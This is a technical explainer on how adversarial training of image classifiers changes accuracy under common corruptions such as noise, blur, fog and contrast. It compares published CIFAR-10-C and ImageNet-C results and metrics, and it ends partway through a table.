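# How adversarial training changes robustness to common image corruptions

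## What are common corruptions and adversarial training, and how is robustness to each measured?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label, such as "frog" or "truck". Most classifiers today are neural networks, which learn by adjusting millions of numerical weights until their labels agree with those of a large training set. They do very well on undamaged test pictures but much worse on pictures altered by common corruptions or adversarial perturbations. Common corruptions are ordinary damage, such as noise from low light, blur from a moving camera, fog, or heavy compression. Adversarial perturbations are small changes, often invisible to people, that an attacker computes to make a particular classifier err. Adversarial training defends against such attacks by training the network on the worst small changes that an attack can find. It also raises accuracy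 under some common corruptions and lowers it under others, although the method does not specifically target them.

Most of the evidence comes from CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes, and ImageNet, which has much larger photographs in a thousand classes. Below, a "standard model" is a classifier trained only on clean images, with random flips and crops. "Clean accuracy" is the share of undamaged test images that a model labels correctly.

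### The corruption benchmarks

In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) built ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C by applying 15 types of corruption to the existing test images. Each type has five severity levels, from 1 (mild) to 5 (strong), which gives 75 corrupted versions of every image.

| Group | Corruption | Effect on the image |
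|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise | adds an independent random amount to every pixel |
| | Shot noise | adds the grain that comes from light arriving in discrete particles |
| | Impulse noise | sets scattered pixel values to their minimum or maximum |
| Blur | Defocus blur | spreads each pixel over a small disc |
| | Frosted glass blur | swaps neighbouring pixels at random and smooths the result |
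| | Motion blur | smears the picture along one direction |
| | Zoom blur | averages the picture with enlarged copies of itself |
| Weather | Snow | lays streaked white flakes over a paler picture |
| | Frost | blends in an image of ice crystals |
| | Fog | adds a random cloud pattern and fades the picture under it |
| | Brightness | makes the whole picture lighter |
| Digital | Contrast | pulls every pixel towards the picture's average |
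| | Elastic transformation | stretches or squeezes small regions |
| | Pixelation | shrinks the picture and enlarges it again into blocks |
| | JPEG compression | discards detail and leaves compression artefacts |

Fog and contrast will come up often, so the details of how they are made matter. YAMLE, a Python package, includes an adapted copy of the benchmark's code. In that copy, the contrast corruption only ever lowers contrast. It subtracts the picture's mean, multiplies what remains by a factor c and adds the mean back. For CIFAR-sized images, c falls from 0.75 at severity 1 to 0.15 at severity 5, so the strongest version keeps 15% of the original variation. Fog also lowers contrast, because the code adds a smooth random cloud pattern and then rescales the sum to fit the old brightness range. For a picture that reaches full white, the rescaling at severity 5 shrinks the original content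 to 40% of its strength.

Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers to use the 15 corruptions only for the final evaluation, because the aim is to measure how well a model performs on corruptions it was not trained or tuned on. Researchers may train on clean images or other distortions, and Hendrycks and Dietterich supply four extra corruptions for tuning (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation).

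The simplest summary score is average accuracy, which is the share of correct labels at each severity, averaged over the five severities and then over the corruptions. CIFAR-10-C has 10,000 test images per severity for every corruption, according to its download page, *CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-10-P* (2019). For a model that gets 85% right, each share therefore has a sampling error of about a third of a percentage point. This error doesn't include the variation between networks trained by the same recipe.

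The other common score is mean corruption error, or mCE. Some corruptions are simply harder than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a model's errors on each corruption by those of a fixed baseline, an early network called AlexNet. If E(s,c) is the model's error rate on corruption c at severity s, then

$$\text{mCE} = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{c}\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

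usually written as a percentage. Lower is better, and AlexNet itself scores 100. ResNet-50, a later and more accurate network, scored 76.7 in their tests, with 57 on brightness and 89 on frosted glass blur.

Average accuracy and mCE can rank two models differently. Suppose AlexNet, the baseline, misclassifies 90% of images under one corruption and 30% under another. Cutting a model's error by three percentage points lowers its ratio to AlexNet's error by about 3 points under the first corruption and 10 under the second, so the same gain improves mCE more on corruptions where AlexNet made fewer errors. Some papers, such as *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020), report both scores.

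Neither score separates robustness to corruption from general accuracy, so Hendrycks and Dietterich also computed a relative mCE, which counts only the errors a model adds when images are corrupted. ResNet-50 scored 105.0 on this measure, slightly worse than AlexNet's 100, so its better mCE came from being a better classifier on clean images. Adversarial training tends to lower clean accuracy, so an adversarially trained model that trails a standard one by a few points on some corruption may trail it by as much on clean images.

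ImageNet-C results from different papers are comparable only if the papers used the same version of the images. The public files are lightly compressed JPEGs, but some researchers apply the corruptions in memory and skip the compression. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) tested one network on both versions of Gaussian noise at severity 5. It classified 57% of the images correctly when they were corrupted in memory and 10% when they came from the public files, though a person can barely tell the two sets apart.

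### Adversarial training

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave adversarial training its usual form. Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss small, where the loss L is a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. Adversarial training puts an opponent inside the average:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\right]$$

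Here x is a training image, y is its correct label, and δ is a perturbation. The opponent can choose any δ whose size is at most the perturbation radius ε. The inner maximum is an attack on the current network, and the outer minimum trains the network against that attack.

Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a deep network. Mądry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which on CIFAR-10 they ran with a radius of 8 and seven steps of size 2, on the usual scale where brightness runs from 0 to 255:

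1. Start from a random perturbation inside the allowed range.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which tells for each pixel whether making it brighter or darker would raise the loss.
3. Move every pixel by the step size in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Put any pixel that has left the allowed range back on its edge. This is the projection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the steps run out, then update the weights on the perturbed image with its original, correct label.

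A pixel with value 100, for example, may end anywhere between 92 and 108. If the random start puts it at 103 and the gradient is positive at each step, the attack raises it to 105 and then 107. The next step would take it to 109, so the projection returns it to 108. The attack changes all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image (32 by 32 pixels in three colours) in this way at once. The next time the image comes up in training, the weights have changed and the attack starts again.

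There is no proof that the attack finds the worst perturbation. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, which suggests that much worse points, if any exist, are hard to reach by following gradients. An optimisation theorem justifies the weight update when the function is smooth and the maximum is exact. Neither condition holds here, so the support for the update is that the adversarial loss falls steadily in practice.

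The method lowers accuracy on clean images. In their experiments, a standard network reached 95.2% on CIFAR-10, while the adversarially trained network classified 87.3% of clean images correctly, and 45.8% when a 20-step version of the attack had perturbed them. These figures are from 2017 and don't show what later defences achieve, but Ford and colleagues ran their corruption tests on the same adversarially trained network, which had been publicly released.

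A norm is a rule for measuring the size of a perturbation. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The ℓ2 norm is straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The perturbations within radius ε form a "ball" around the image, which is round in ℓ2 but a cube in ℓ∞, because each pixel value can change by up to ε regardless of the others. For ℓ∞, PGD steps by the sign of the gradient, as in the example above. For ℓ2, it scales the gradient to a fixed length and, if the perturbation grows longer than ε, shrinks it back to that length.

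On CIFAR-10, the usual radii are 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2, with brightness scaled from 0 to 1. The ℓ∞ radius lets every pixel value change by about 3% of the full range. The ℓ2 radius limits the combined change, so an attacker could move one value half-way across the range or all 3,072 values by less than 1% each. The sizes of the two balls can't be compared directly. A perturbation that uses the whole ℓ∞ allowance everywhere has an ℓ2 length of about 1.7, more than three times the ℓ2 radius.

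Common corruptions lie far outside the perturbation balls used in adversarial training. In YAMLE's copy of the CIFAR-10-C code, Gaussian noise has a standard deviation of 0.04 at severity 1 and 0.10 at severity 5, giving typical ℓ2 lengths of about 2.2 and 5.5. Even at severity 1, that is more than four times the usual ℓ2 radius. The training objective covers only perturbations inside the ball, and *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions* (Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2021) points out that, given these distances, it is not obvious why adversarial training should help with corruptions at all.

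Experiments in this area nearly always compare adversarial training with Gaussian augmentation, which takes less computation. It trains on images with random noise added and involves no attack. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Lopes et al., 2019) draws a noise level at random between zero and a maximum σ, which is 0.1 for CIFAR-10 and 0.4 for ImageNet, then adds independent Gaussian noise of that level to every pixel and clips the result to the valid range. This trains the network to do well on average over random perturbations, whereas adversarial training trains it to do well on the worst one.

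However, Gaussian augmentation partly breaks the rule that the benchmark's corruptions are only for testing. With a ceiling of 0.1, the strongest training noise equals severity 5 of the benchmark's Gaussian noise, so a high score on that corruption is not evidence of robustness to unseen corruptions. The two other noise corruptions are also similar to Gaussian noise. Ford and colleagues leave Gaussian noise out of their overall averages.

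### Two measures, one set of errors

Ford and colleagues define both kinds of robustness using the error set E, which contains all the possible inputs that a model labels wrongly. They assume that damaging an image never changes its correct label, so "frog" is still the correct label for a picture of a frog after fog is added.

Corruption robustness is a matter of how much of a distribution falls in that set. Let q be the distribution of, say, foggy images. The robustness of the model to fog is the probability that a random draw from q lands outside E:

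$$P_{x\sim q}\left[x\notin E\right]$$

This is just accuracy on foggy images, and anyone with the damaged test set can estimate it by counting.

Adversarial robustness depends on how near the closest point of E lies. Let p be the distribution of clean images and d(x, E) the distance from an image x to the nearest error. Then adversarial robustness at radius ε is

$$P_{x\sim p}\left[d(x,E)>\varepsilon\right]$$

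the share of clean images with no misclassified point within ε.

A network could be robust to random noise without being robust to adversarial perturbations, or the reverse. Its error set might include a thin sliver very close to a clean image, which random noise would almost never hit but an attacker would quickly find. Or the error set might fill a large region farther away, so that noise often lands in it while every small perturbation is harmless. Whether the error sets of real networks look like this has to be determined by experiment.

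The second quantity is also much harder to measure. Finding the exact distance to the nearest error is NP-hard for each test image, as Ford and colleagues note, so in practice no known method does it efficiently for large networks. Researchers instead run an attack such as PGD and count the images that the network still classifies correctly. An attack can miss errors that exist, so the published figure is an upper estimate of robustness, and a weak attack inflates it.

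### Spatial frequency

Norms measure the size of a change to an image, but not how the change is arranged across it. Spatial frequency, the rate at which brightness varies from place to place, describes that arrangement. Broad shading has low frequency, and fine grain has high frequency.

A row of four pixels with brightness 0.7, 0.7, 0.3, 0.3 has one bright stretch and one dark stretch, which is a low-frequency pattern. Reordering the pixels as 0.7, 0.3, 0.7, 0.3 makes the brightness alternate at every pixel, which is the highest frequency four pixels can hold. The two rows differ only in frequency, since both average 0.5 and are the same distance from a flat grey row in both ℓ2 and ℓ∞.

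Most rows are mixtures, and the Fourier transform is the calculation that takes them apart. Consider a row that darkens evenly: 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2. It is the sum of three pieces:

- a flat row of 0.5;
- 0.2 times the slow pattern (+1, +1, −1, −1);
- 0.1 times the fast pattern (+1, −1, +1, −1).

(Other rows may also include a copy of the slow pattern shifted by one pixel, but its share in this row is zero.) The "energy" of a piece is the sum of its squared values, which is 0.16 for the slow pattern and 0.04 for the fast one. Excluding the flat part, four fifths of this row's energy is at the low frequency.

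A picture works the same way in two dimensions, except that the patterns are striped waves, each with its own direction and spacing. The two-dimensional Fourier transform gives the strength and position of every wave. For a CIFAR-10 image, it produces a 32 by 32 grid of numbers per colour channel, usually plotted with the lowest frequencies in the centre and the highest towards the edges. Adding all the waves together restores the picture exactly, and their energies add up to the squared ℓ2 norm of the picture, apart from a constant factor. A perturbation limited to a given ℓ2 norm can therefore have its energy at any one frequency or spread over many.

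Most of the energy in natural images is at low frequencies. Yin and colleagues averaged the strength of each frequency over all the CIFAR-10 validation images and found it concentrated around the centre of the grid, where the lowest frequencies are. In a photograph of a horse in a field, for example, most pixels look much like their neighbours, and only edges and texture require high frequencies.

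Because of this imbalance, Yin and colleagues call a corruption "high-frequency" or "low-frequency" relative to natural images. They subtract the clean image from the corrupted one and compare how the energy of the difference is distributed across frequencies with the distribution in natural images. For example, the contrast corruption at severity 5 on CIFAR-10-C removes 85% of every pattern except the flat one, so in the row above it takes 0.17 from the slow pattern and 0.085 from the fast one. The change has the same mix of frequencies as the variation in the picture, which in a natural image is mostly low-frequency.

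## Which corruptions does adversarial training help, and which does it hurt?

Adversarial training helps most with noise and frosted glass blur, and hurts most with fog and low contrast. The usual evidence is an experiment on CIFAR-10-C by Ford and colleagues, who compared the adversarially trained network released by Mądry and colleagues with networks they trained themselves. Averaged over fifteen corruptions and five severities, the adversarially trained network classified 80.9% of images correctly, compared with 76.3% for the standard network.

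The public network is an ℓ∞ model with the usual radius of 8 on the 0–255 scale. Ford and colleagues' standard model is a Wide ResNet-28-10, a 28-layer network whose layers are ten times the usual width. They also trained two copies with Gaussian augmentation, one at σ = 0.1 and one at σ = 0.4. They tested all four networks on the public CIFAR-10-C files, which store uncompressed pixel values and so avoid the JPEG problem with ImageNet-C.

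Their fifteen corruptions are the benchmark's, except that speckle noise and Gaussian blur replace Gaussian noise and frost. Both replacements are among the extras that Hendrycks and Dietterich supplied for tuning. The table gives percentage accuracy, averaged over the five severities.

| Corruption | Standard | Adversarially trained | Change | Gaussian augmentation (σ = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
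| Frosted glass blur | 51.1 | 80.2 | +29.1 | 79.6 |
| Shot noise | 59.3 | 82.8 | +23.5 | 91.8 |
| Speckle noise | 62.8 | 81.8 | +19.0 | 91.1 |
| Impulse noise | 53.3 | 68.8 | +15.5 | 81.5 |
| Pixelation | 74.0 | 85.3 | +11.3 | 89.0 |
| JPEG compression | 77.2 | 85.4 | +8.2 | 90.0 |
| Gaussian blur | 75.3 | 82.1 | +6.8 | 74.2 |
| Zoom blur | 79.9 | 82.8 | +2.9 | 77.2 |
| Motion blur | 81.2 | 80.5 | −0.7 | 71.6 |
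| Snow | 83.3 | 82.6 | −0.7 | 87.3 |
| Defocus blur | 85.5 | 83.5 | −2.0 | 80.0 |
| Elastic transformation | 84.8 | 81.8 | −3.0 | 82.2 |
| Brightness | 94.0 | 87.1 | −6.9 | 91.8 |
| Contrast | 92.2 | 77.0 | −15.2 | 58.9 |
| Fog | 90.4 | 72.7 | −17.7 | 71.5 |
| Average | 76.3 | 80.9 | +4.6 | 81.2 |

Adversarial training raised accuracy on eight corruptions and lowered it on seven. The overall average rose only because of gains on glass blur and the three kinds of noise, the four corruptions where the standard network did worst. On the other eleven, average accuracy fell from 83.4% to 81.9%. The three largest losses were on brightness, contrast and fog, the three corruptions where the standard network did best. As a result, accuracy varies much less across corruptions for the adversarially trained network, from 69% to 87%, than for the standard network, from 51% to 94%.

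The results on blur are weaker than short summaries of the experiment suggest. Glass blur gained 29 points, but it is unusual because it randomly swaps neighbouring pixels as well as smoothing them. Gaussian blur gained 6.8 points and zoom blur 2.9, while motion blur and defocus blur fell slightly. Without glass blur, the average gain is under two points. Losses as small as those on motion blur and snow are best read as no change, since two standard networks can easily differ by that much.

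Gaussian augmentation at σ = 0.1 averaged 81.2% overall, almost the same as adversarial training. It did better on every kind of noise, as expected from training on noise, but worse on all five blurs. The two methods reduced accuracy on fog by about the same amount. On contrast, Gaussian augmentation reduced accuracy more than twice as much as adversarial training did, so the loss there is not specific to adversarial training. With stronger noise (σ = 0.4), accuracy on contrast fell to 41.5% and the overall average fell to 74.7%, below that of the standard network.

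### Fog and contrast at each severity

The losses on fog and contrast grow steeply with severity. The next table gives Ford and colleagues' accuracies in per cent, with their severities of 0 to 4 renumbered as 1 to 5 to match the benchmark. "Gaussian" is the network trained with Gaussian noise of σ = 0.1.

| Severity | Fog: standard | Fog: adversarial | Fog: Gaussian | Contrast: standard | Contrast: adversarial | Contrast: Gaussian |
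|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.9 | 86.8 | 91.5 | 94.7 | 86.7 | 90.5 |
| 2 | 94.8 | 84.7 | 86.1 | 94.2 | 84.6 | 77.1 |
| 3 | 94.0 | 79.2 | 77.9 | 93.7 | 82.1 | 63.7 |
| 4 | 91.7 | 68.4 | 64.1 | 92.5 | 76.4 | 43.7 |
| 5 | 76.6 | 44.2 | 38.0 | 85.7 | 55.3 | 19.4 |

The standard network is robust to low contrast. Its accuracy falls by about two points between severity 1 and severity 4, and is still 85.7% at severity 5, where only 15% of the picture's original variation remains. The adversarially trained network gets 55.3% at that severity, and the network trained with Gaussian noise gets 19.4%. Guessing among the ten classes would get about 10%.

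At severity 1, the adversarially trained network's error rate is about 8 points higher than the standard network's on both fog and contrast. At severity 5, the gap is 30 points on contrast and 32 points on fog, where the adversarially trained network has an error rate of 55.8% and the standard network 23.4%. An average over severities therefore understates the loss in thick fog and overstates it in light haze.

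These figures are from the preprint of January 2019. Ford and colleagues published a later version at the machine-learning conference ICML that year, with Gilmer as first author. Yin and colleagues cite the ICML version but repeat the preprint's figures for the most severe contrast corruption, 85.66% and 55.29%. Ford and colleagues end the preprint's abstract by recommending that people who propose defences against adversarial attacks also test them on benchmarks such as ImageNet-C. In the published abstract, they instead propose measuring test error in noisy images, which takes less computation.

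The preprint's advice is better for finding the losses described here. The adversarially trained network gains most on noise, so a researcher who measured only error in noise would see a large improvement and miss the trouble with fog. Ford and colleagues warn in the preprint's appendix that tests on random noise or worst-case perturbations alone won't expose all of a model's failings.

### How much of the loss comes from lower clean accuracy?

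Some of the losses above may just reflect the general drop in clean accuracy that adversarial training causes. Yin and colleagues report clean accuracy alongside the corruption results for their own standard and Gaussian-augmented networks (σ up to 0.1) and for an adversarially trained one. The last column of the table below divides the adversarially trained network's error by the standard network's, so a number above 1 means more errors after adversarial training.

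| Images | Standard (%) | Gaussian (%) | Adversarially trained (%) | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.26 | 93.69 | 87.25 | 3.41 |
| Fog | 89.97 | 71.94 | 72.63 | 2.73 |
| Brightness | 94.93 | 92.44 | 87.05 | 2.55 |
| Elastic transformation | 86.00 | 84.29 | 81.75 | 1.30 |
| Contrast | 82.25 | 57.03 | 77.00 | 1.30 |
| Snow | 85.05 | 88.35 | 82.58 | 1.17 |
| Defocus blur | 84.56 | 83.71 | 83.55 | 1.07 |
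| Motion blur | 80.79 | 77.15 | 80.45 | 1.02 |
| Zoom blur | 80.46 | 81.63 | 82.79 | 0.88 |
| JPEG compression | 80.09 | 90.78 | 85.41 | 0.73 |
| Impulse noise | 54.28 | 83.08 | 68.81 | 0.68 |
| Gaussian blur | 72.73 | 79.07 | 82.13 | 0.66 |
| Speckle noise | 70.41 | 91.71 | 81.83 | 0.61 |
| Pixelation | 73.17 | 89.83 | 85.31 | 0.55 |
| Shot noise | 67.73 | 92.33 | 82.75 | 0.53 |
| Frosted glass blur | 56.77 | 80.46 | 80.17 | 0.46 |

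Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 9.0 points, from 96.3% to 87.3%, and accuracy on brightened images by 7.9 points. The drop in clean accuracy roughly accounts for the drop on brightened images, since the adversarially trained network does almost exactly as well on brightened images as on clean ones.

Fog is the only one of the fifteen corruptions that lowers the adversarially trained network's accuracy more than the standard network's. Compared with clean images, fog lowers accuracy by 14.6 points for the adversarially trained network and 6.3 points for the standard one. Adversarial training reduced accuracy on foggy images by 17.3 points, nearly twice the reduction on clean images.

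By the same subtraction, adversarial training looks better on the blurs. Defocus blur lowers the standard network's accuracy by 11.7 points and the adversarially trained network's by only 3.7. Adversarial training did make the network less sensitive to defocus blur, but it also lowered accuracy on clean images, so the two networks are about equally accurate on blurred images.

The two papers disagree about how much adversarial training lowers accuracy on low-contrast images. The loss is 15.2 points in Ford and colleagues' figures but only 5.3 in Yin and colleagues', which is less than the fall in clean accuracy and so shows no extra harm from low contrast. The disagreement comes from the standard networks, which score 92.2% in Ford and colleagues and 82.3% in Yin and colleagues, since both papers give the adversarially trained network 77.0%. Both standard networks are Wide ResNet-28-10s trained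 with flips and crops, and neither paper explains the gap. Yin and colleagues' standard network does worse on average over all five severities than Ford and colleagues' does at the most severe.

So the size of the loss on contrast depends heavily on which standard network is the baseline, unlike the loss on fog, where the standard networks get 90.4% and 90.0%. Ford and colleagues' severity table also shows that lower clean accuracy can't fully explain the loss on either corruption in their data. Their standard network gets about 95% on clean images, roughly 8 points more than the adversarially trained one, and the gap at severity 1 is also 8 points. Lower clean accuracy could explain a constant gap of about that size, but hardly one that grows to 30 points.

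Gaussian augmentation lowers accuracy on the contrast corruption whichever baseline is used. Yin and colleagues' noise-trained network loses 25 points on contrast but only 2.6 on clean images, and Ford and colleagues' loses 33 on contrast. The change in clean accuracy explains very little of either contrast loss.

The two papers almost certainly report results for the same public adversarially trained network, so they are not independent evidence of what adversarial training does. Their figures for that network agree to within about a tenth of a point on all fifteen corruptions, much more closely than figures for separately trained networks would, and its clean accuracy matches the 87.3% that Mądry and colleagues reported. The evidence so far therefore compares one adversarially trained network with two standard ones.

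The two networks compared also differ in more than their training method. According to the notes to the public release, *cifar10 challenge* (Madry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017), the adversarially trained network is based on a different wide residual design, "w32-10". The release also includes a naturally trained network, which would have been a closer control than a Wide ResNet trained elsewhere with other code. The effect of these differences is probably small compared with the 17-point loss on fog. Madry and colleagues' own standard network reached 95.2% on clean images, about a point less than Yin and colleagues' did, so perhaps one point of the nine-point fall in clean accuracy is unrelated to adversarial training.

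### Why average accuracy and mCE disagree

Whether adversarial training made the network more robust to corruption overall depends on the metric. In Yin and colleagues' results, average accuracy improved from 77.3% to 81.0%, but mean corruption error (mCE), where lower is better, worsened from 100 to 108. Both scores are calculated from the same fifteen accuracies.

They disagree because mCE averages ratios of errors. Yin and colleagues use their own standard network as the baseline instead of AlexNet, so the standard network scores 100 by definition, and the adversarially trained network's score is the average of the fifteen corruption ratios in the table above, without the one for clean images, times 100. Three of the corruptions show how this works:

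- On glass blur the error fell from 43.2% to 19.8%, a ratio of 0.46.
- On brightness it rose from 5.1% to 13.0%, a ratio of about 2.6.
- On fog it rose from 10.0% to 27.4%, a ratio of about 2.7.

Accuracy rises by 23.4 percentage points on glass blur and falls by 7.9 on brightness, so the gain is about three times the loss. But the loss has almost three times the effect on mCE, because the ratio for brightness is 1.55 above 1, while the ratio for glass blur is 0.54 below 1.

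The mCE of 108 indicates a loss of robustness only because of brightness and fog. The ratios for the other thirteen corruptions average 0.84, which would give an mCE of 84, a clear improvement. Most of the brightness ratio reflects lower clean accuracy, as the figures in the previous section showed, so the mCE of 108 partly measures the network's accuracy on uncorrupted images.

The choice of baseline matters here too. Applying the same formula to Ford and colleagues' accuracies gives an mCE of about 114, which makes the adversarially trained network look worse even though its errors are the same. The score is high mainly because their standard network makes so few errors on contrast (7.8%) that the adversarially trained network's 23.0% is 2.9 times as high.

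A third score, similar to Hendrycks and Dietterich's relative mCE, measures only the accuracy each network loses when the images are corrupted. Yin and colleagues' three networks score as follows.

| Score | Standard | Gaussian augmentation | Adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy on corrupted images (higher is better) | 77.3% | 82.9% | 81.0% |
| mCE against the standard network (lower is better) | 100 | 98 | 108 |
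| Fall from clean accuracy, in points (lower is better) | 19.0 | 10.8 | 6.3 |

The adversarially trained network ranks first, second or last, depending on the row. It looks best when scored by its drop from clean accuracy, but that score is the least useful by itself, because a network that guessed at random would lose no accuracy on corrupted images.

Someone choosing a network probably cares most about how many mistakes it will make, which depends on how many of the pictures are corrupted and in what way. On Yin and colleagues' figures, adversarial training lowers accuracy by 9.0 points on clean pictures and raises it by 3.7 points on corrupted ones. If all fifteen corruptions and all five severities are equally common, it therefore reduces the total number of errors only when more than about 71% of the pictures are corrupted. For Gaussian augmentation, which loses less accuracy on clean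 pictures and gains more on corrupted ones, the threshold is about 31%. If fog were the only corruption, neither method would reduce errors, however many pictures were foggy, because both networks do worse than the standard one on clean and foggy pictures alike.

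## Does the pattern depend on training strength, dataset and model?

Adversarial training reduces robustness to fog and contrast changes at every training strength and in every network below with separate figures for these corruptions, on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The gains on other corruptions vary much more. On CIFAR-10 they are larger when the attack used in training is weaker than usual, and on ImageNet they are often small or missing.

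Papers have therefore disagreed about whether adversarial training helps with corruptions. Ford and colleagues found that it raised average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (Rusak, Schott and colleagues, 2020) found that it lowered average accuracy on ImageNet-C by ten percentage points. Hendrycks and Dietterich had earlier reported an improvement on Tiny ImageNet-C, a version of the benchmark with smaller pictures. That result is weak evidence because, as Rusak and colleagues point out, the defence used, adversarial logit pairing, later proved not to make networks more robust to attacks.

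### A smaller radius works better for corruptions

Kireev and colleagues trace much of the disagreement to the perturbation radius. Earlier papers had tested public networks trained by other groups, without tuning the radius for corruptions. Kireev's group trained an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 with ℓ∞ adversarial training at a range of radii, and measured average accuracy on the 15 corruptions of CIFAR-10-C. Adversarial training with a radius of 1/255 raised accuracy from the standard network's 74.5% or so to 82.7%, but the usual radius of 8/255 lowered it slightly, to 73.8%.

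They attribute the pattern to two opposing effects. Training on attacks makes the network less sensitive to many kinds of change, but also worse at recognising undamaged pictures. At a radius of 1/255, accuracy on undamaged pictures falls only from 95.1% to 93.3%. At larger radii it falls further, and accuracy on corrupted pictures eventually falls too. The network that best resists attacks is therefore usually not the best one for handling corruptions.

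The result at 8/255 doesn't match the 4.6-point gain that Ford and colleagues found at the same radius. Kireev and colleagues attribute the difference to their smaller network and different training settings. They also trained a Wide ResNet-28-10, the design of Ford's standard network, and tuned the radius for it. Accuracy on CIFAR-10-C rose from 75.6% to 84.8%, a gain of 9.2 points, compared with about 8 for the smaller network. A well-chosen radius helps both networks by a similar amount. At 8/255, even the direction of the average change seems to depend on the network and how it was trained.

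Another way to weaken adversarial training is to leave some of the training images clean. Kireev and colleagues tried attacking 25%, 50%, 75% or all of them. At a small radius, attacking every image did about as well as attacking 75% and better than attacking fewer. Training is also faster at small radii because a one-step attack is enough. It took 1.3 hours on one graphics processor, compared with 0.8 for standard training. At 8/255, Kireev and colleagues switched to ten steps of PGD, because a network trained on one-step attacks at a large radius may learn to resist only those.

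Training with ℓ2 perturbations worked slightly better than with ℓ∞. The best ℓ2 radius was 0.1, a fifth of the usual 0.5. At that radius, accuracy was 93.6% on clean images and 83.4% on corrupted ones, compared with 95.1% and 74.6% for the standard network. If all corruptions and severities are equally common, this network makes fewer errors overall than the standard one once about 15% of images are corrupted, compared with about 71% for the public network of Mądry and colleagues. Unlike the public network, it also improves on the standard network by both summary scores. Its mCE relative to the standard network is about 80, compared with 108 for the public network.

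Kireev and colleagues chose these radii by looking at the test corruptions, which the benchmark's designers ask people not to do. This probably didn't matter much, because they arrived at the same radii on CIFAR-10 when they chose again using only the four extra corruptions.

### Fog and contrast fall at every radius

The table shows how accuracy on individual CIFAR-10-C corruptions changes as the radius grows in the ℓ2 experiments. Accuracies are in per cent, averaged over the five severities. A radius of 0 is standard training, and the last column averages all 15 corruptions.

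| ℓ2 radius | Gaussian noise | Glass blur | Frost | Brightness | Fog | Contrast | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.1 | 56.6 | 80.6 | 93.3 | 88.5 | 76.4 | 74.6 |
| 0.01 | 59.6 | 62.7 | 84.4 | 93.2 | 86.7 | 72.3 | 78.2 |
| 0.05 | 76.0 | 72.9 | 87.5 | 93.0 | 80.8 | 65.9 | 81.9 |
| 0.08 | 81.3 | 76.1 | 87.5 | 92.5 | 78.5 | 63.7 | 83.1 |
| 0.1 | 83.4 | 77.2 | 86.9 | 92.0 | 77.5 | 63.5 | 83.4 |
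| 0.15 | 84.6 | 80.7 | 86.4 | 91.3 | 74.4 | 61.1 | 83.3 |
| 0.2 | 85.1 | 81.6 | 85.7 | 90.2 | 71.5 | 59.3 | 82.9 |
| 0.5 | 83.8 | 81.5 | 79.7 | 85.4 | 61.5 | 50.5 | 79.4 |
| 1 | 78.4 | 76.7 | 71.5 | 79.0 | 54.1 | 44.0 | 73.7 |

Accuracy on fog and contrast falls with each increase in radius. Even a radius of 0.01, a fiftieth of the usual one, lowers accuracy by 1.8 points on fog and 4.1 on contrast. Every radius in the table that improves accuracy on noise reduces it on fog and contrast, though a smaller radius can give a better trade-off. Reducing the radius from 0.1 to 0.05 lowers average accuracy by 1.5 points but regains 3.3 points on fog and 2.4 on contrast.

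For other corruptions, the best radius is somewhere in the middle and varies a lot. It is about 0.05 to 0.08 for frost, 0.2 for Gaussian noise and glass blur, and 0.5 for impulse noise, where accuracy rises from 51.5% to 79.7%. The radius with the best average accuracy is a compromise between these.

Some of the losses in the earlier CIFAR-10 results came from training too strongly. At the usual ℓ2 radius of 0.5, accuracy rises on eight corruptions and falls on seven, the same counts as in Ford and colleagues' results. At a radius of 0.1, it rises on twelve and falls only on fog, contrast and brightness. Accuracy on elastic transformation and frost falls at the larger radius but rises at the smaller one, and accuracy on defocus blur goes from no change to a gain of 3.3 points.

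The small radius also helps separate those three losses from the fall in clean accuracy. At a radius of 0.1, accuracy is 1.5 points lower than the standard network's on clean pictures and 1.3 points lower on brightened ones, so the fall in clean accuracy could account for all of the brightness loss. But accuracy falls by far more on fog (11.0 points) and contrast (12.9 points).

This is better evidence on contrast than the two earlier CIFAR-10 papers provide, because Kireev and colleagues trained all their networks with the same architecture and mostly the same settings. Their standard network scores 76.4% on contrast, lower than the standard networks in both earlier papers, and adversarial training lowers the score further.

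The ℓ2 distance between a clean picture and its corrupted version doesn't predict whether adversarial training will help with that corruption. Kireev and colleagues measured average distances on CIFAR-10 at severity 5 of 10.2 for fog, 10.3 for frost and 13.0 for brightness. At a training radius of 0.1, accuracy rises by 6.3 points on frost, barely changes on brightness and falls by 11.0 points on fog.

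### Why group averages hide the losses

Kireev and colleagues also write that ℓ2 adversarial training "helps for *each* corruption type", where "type" means one of the benchmark's four groups. This can seem to contradict their table, but a group's average can rise while the figure for one of its corruptions falls. The next table averages their figures for individual corruptions within each group, at a radius of 0.1.

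| Group | Standard (%) | Adversarially trained (%) | Change | Corruptions that lose accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 52.9 | 81.6 | +28.7 | none |
| Blur | 74.8 | 83.2 | +8.4 | none |
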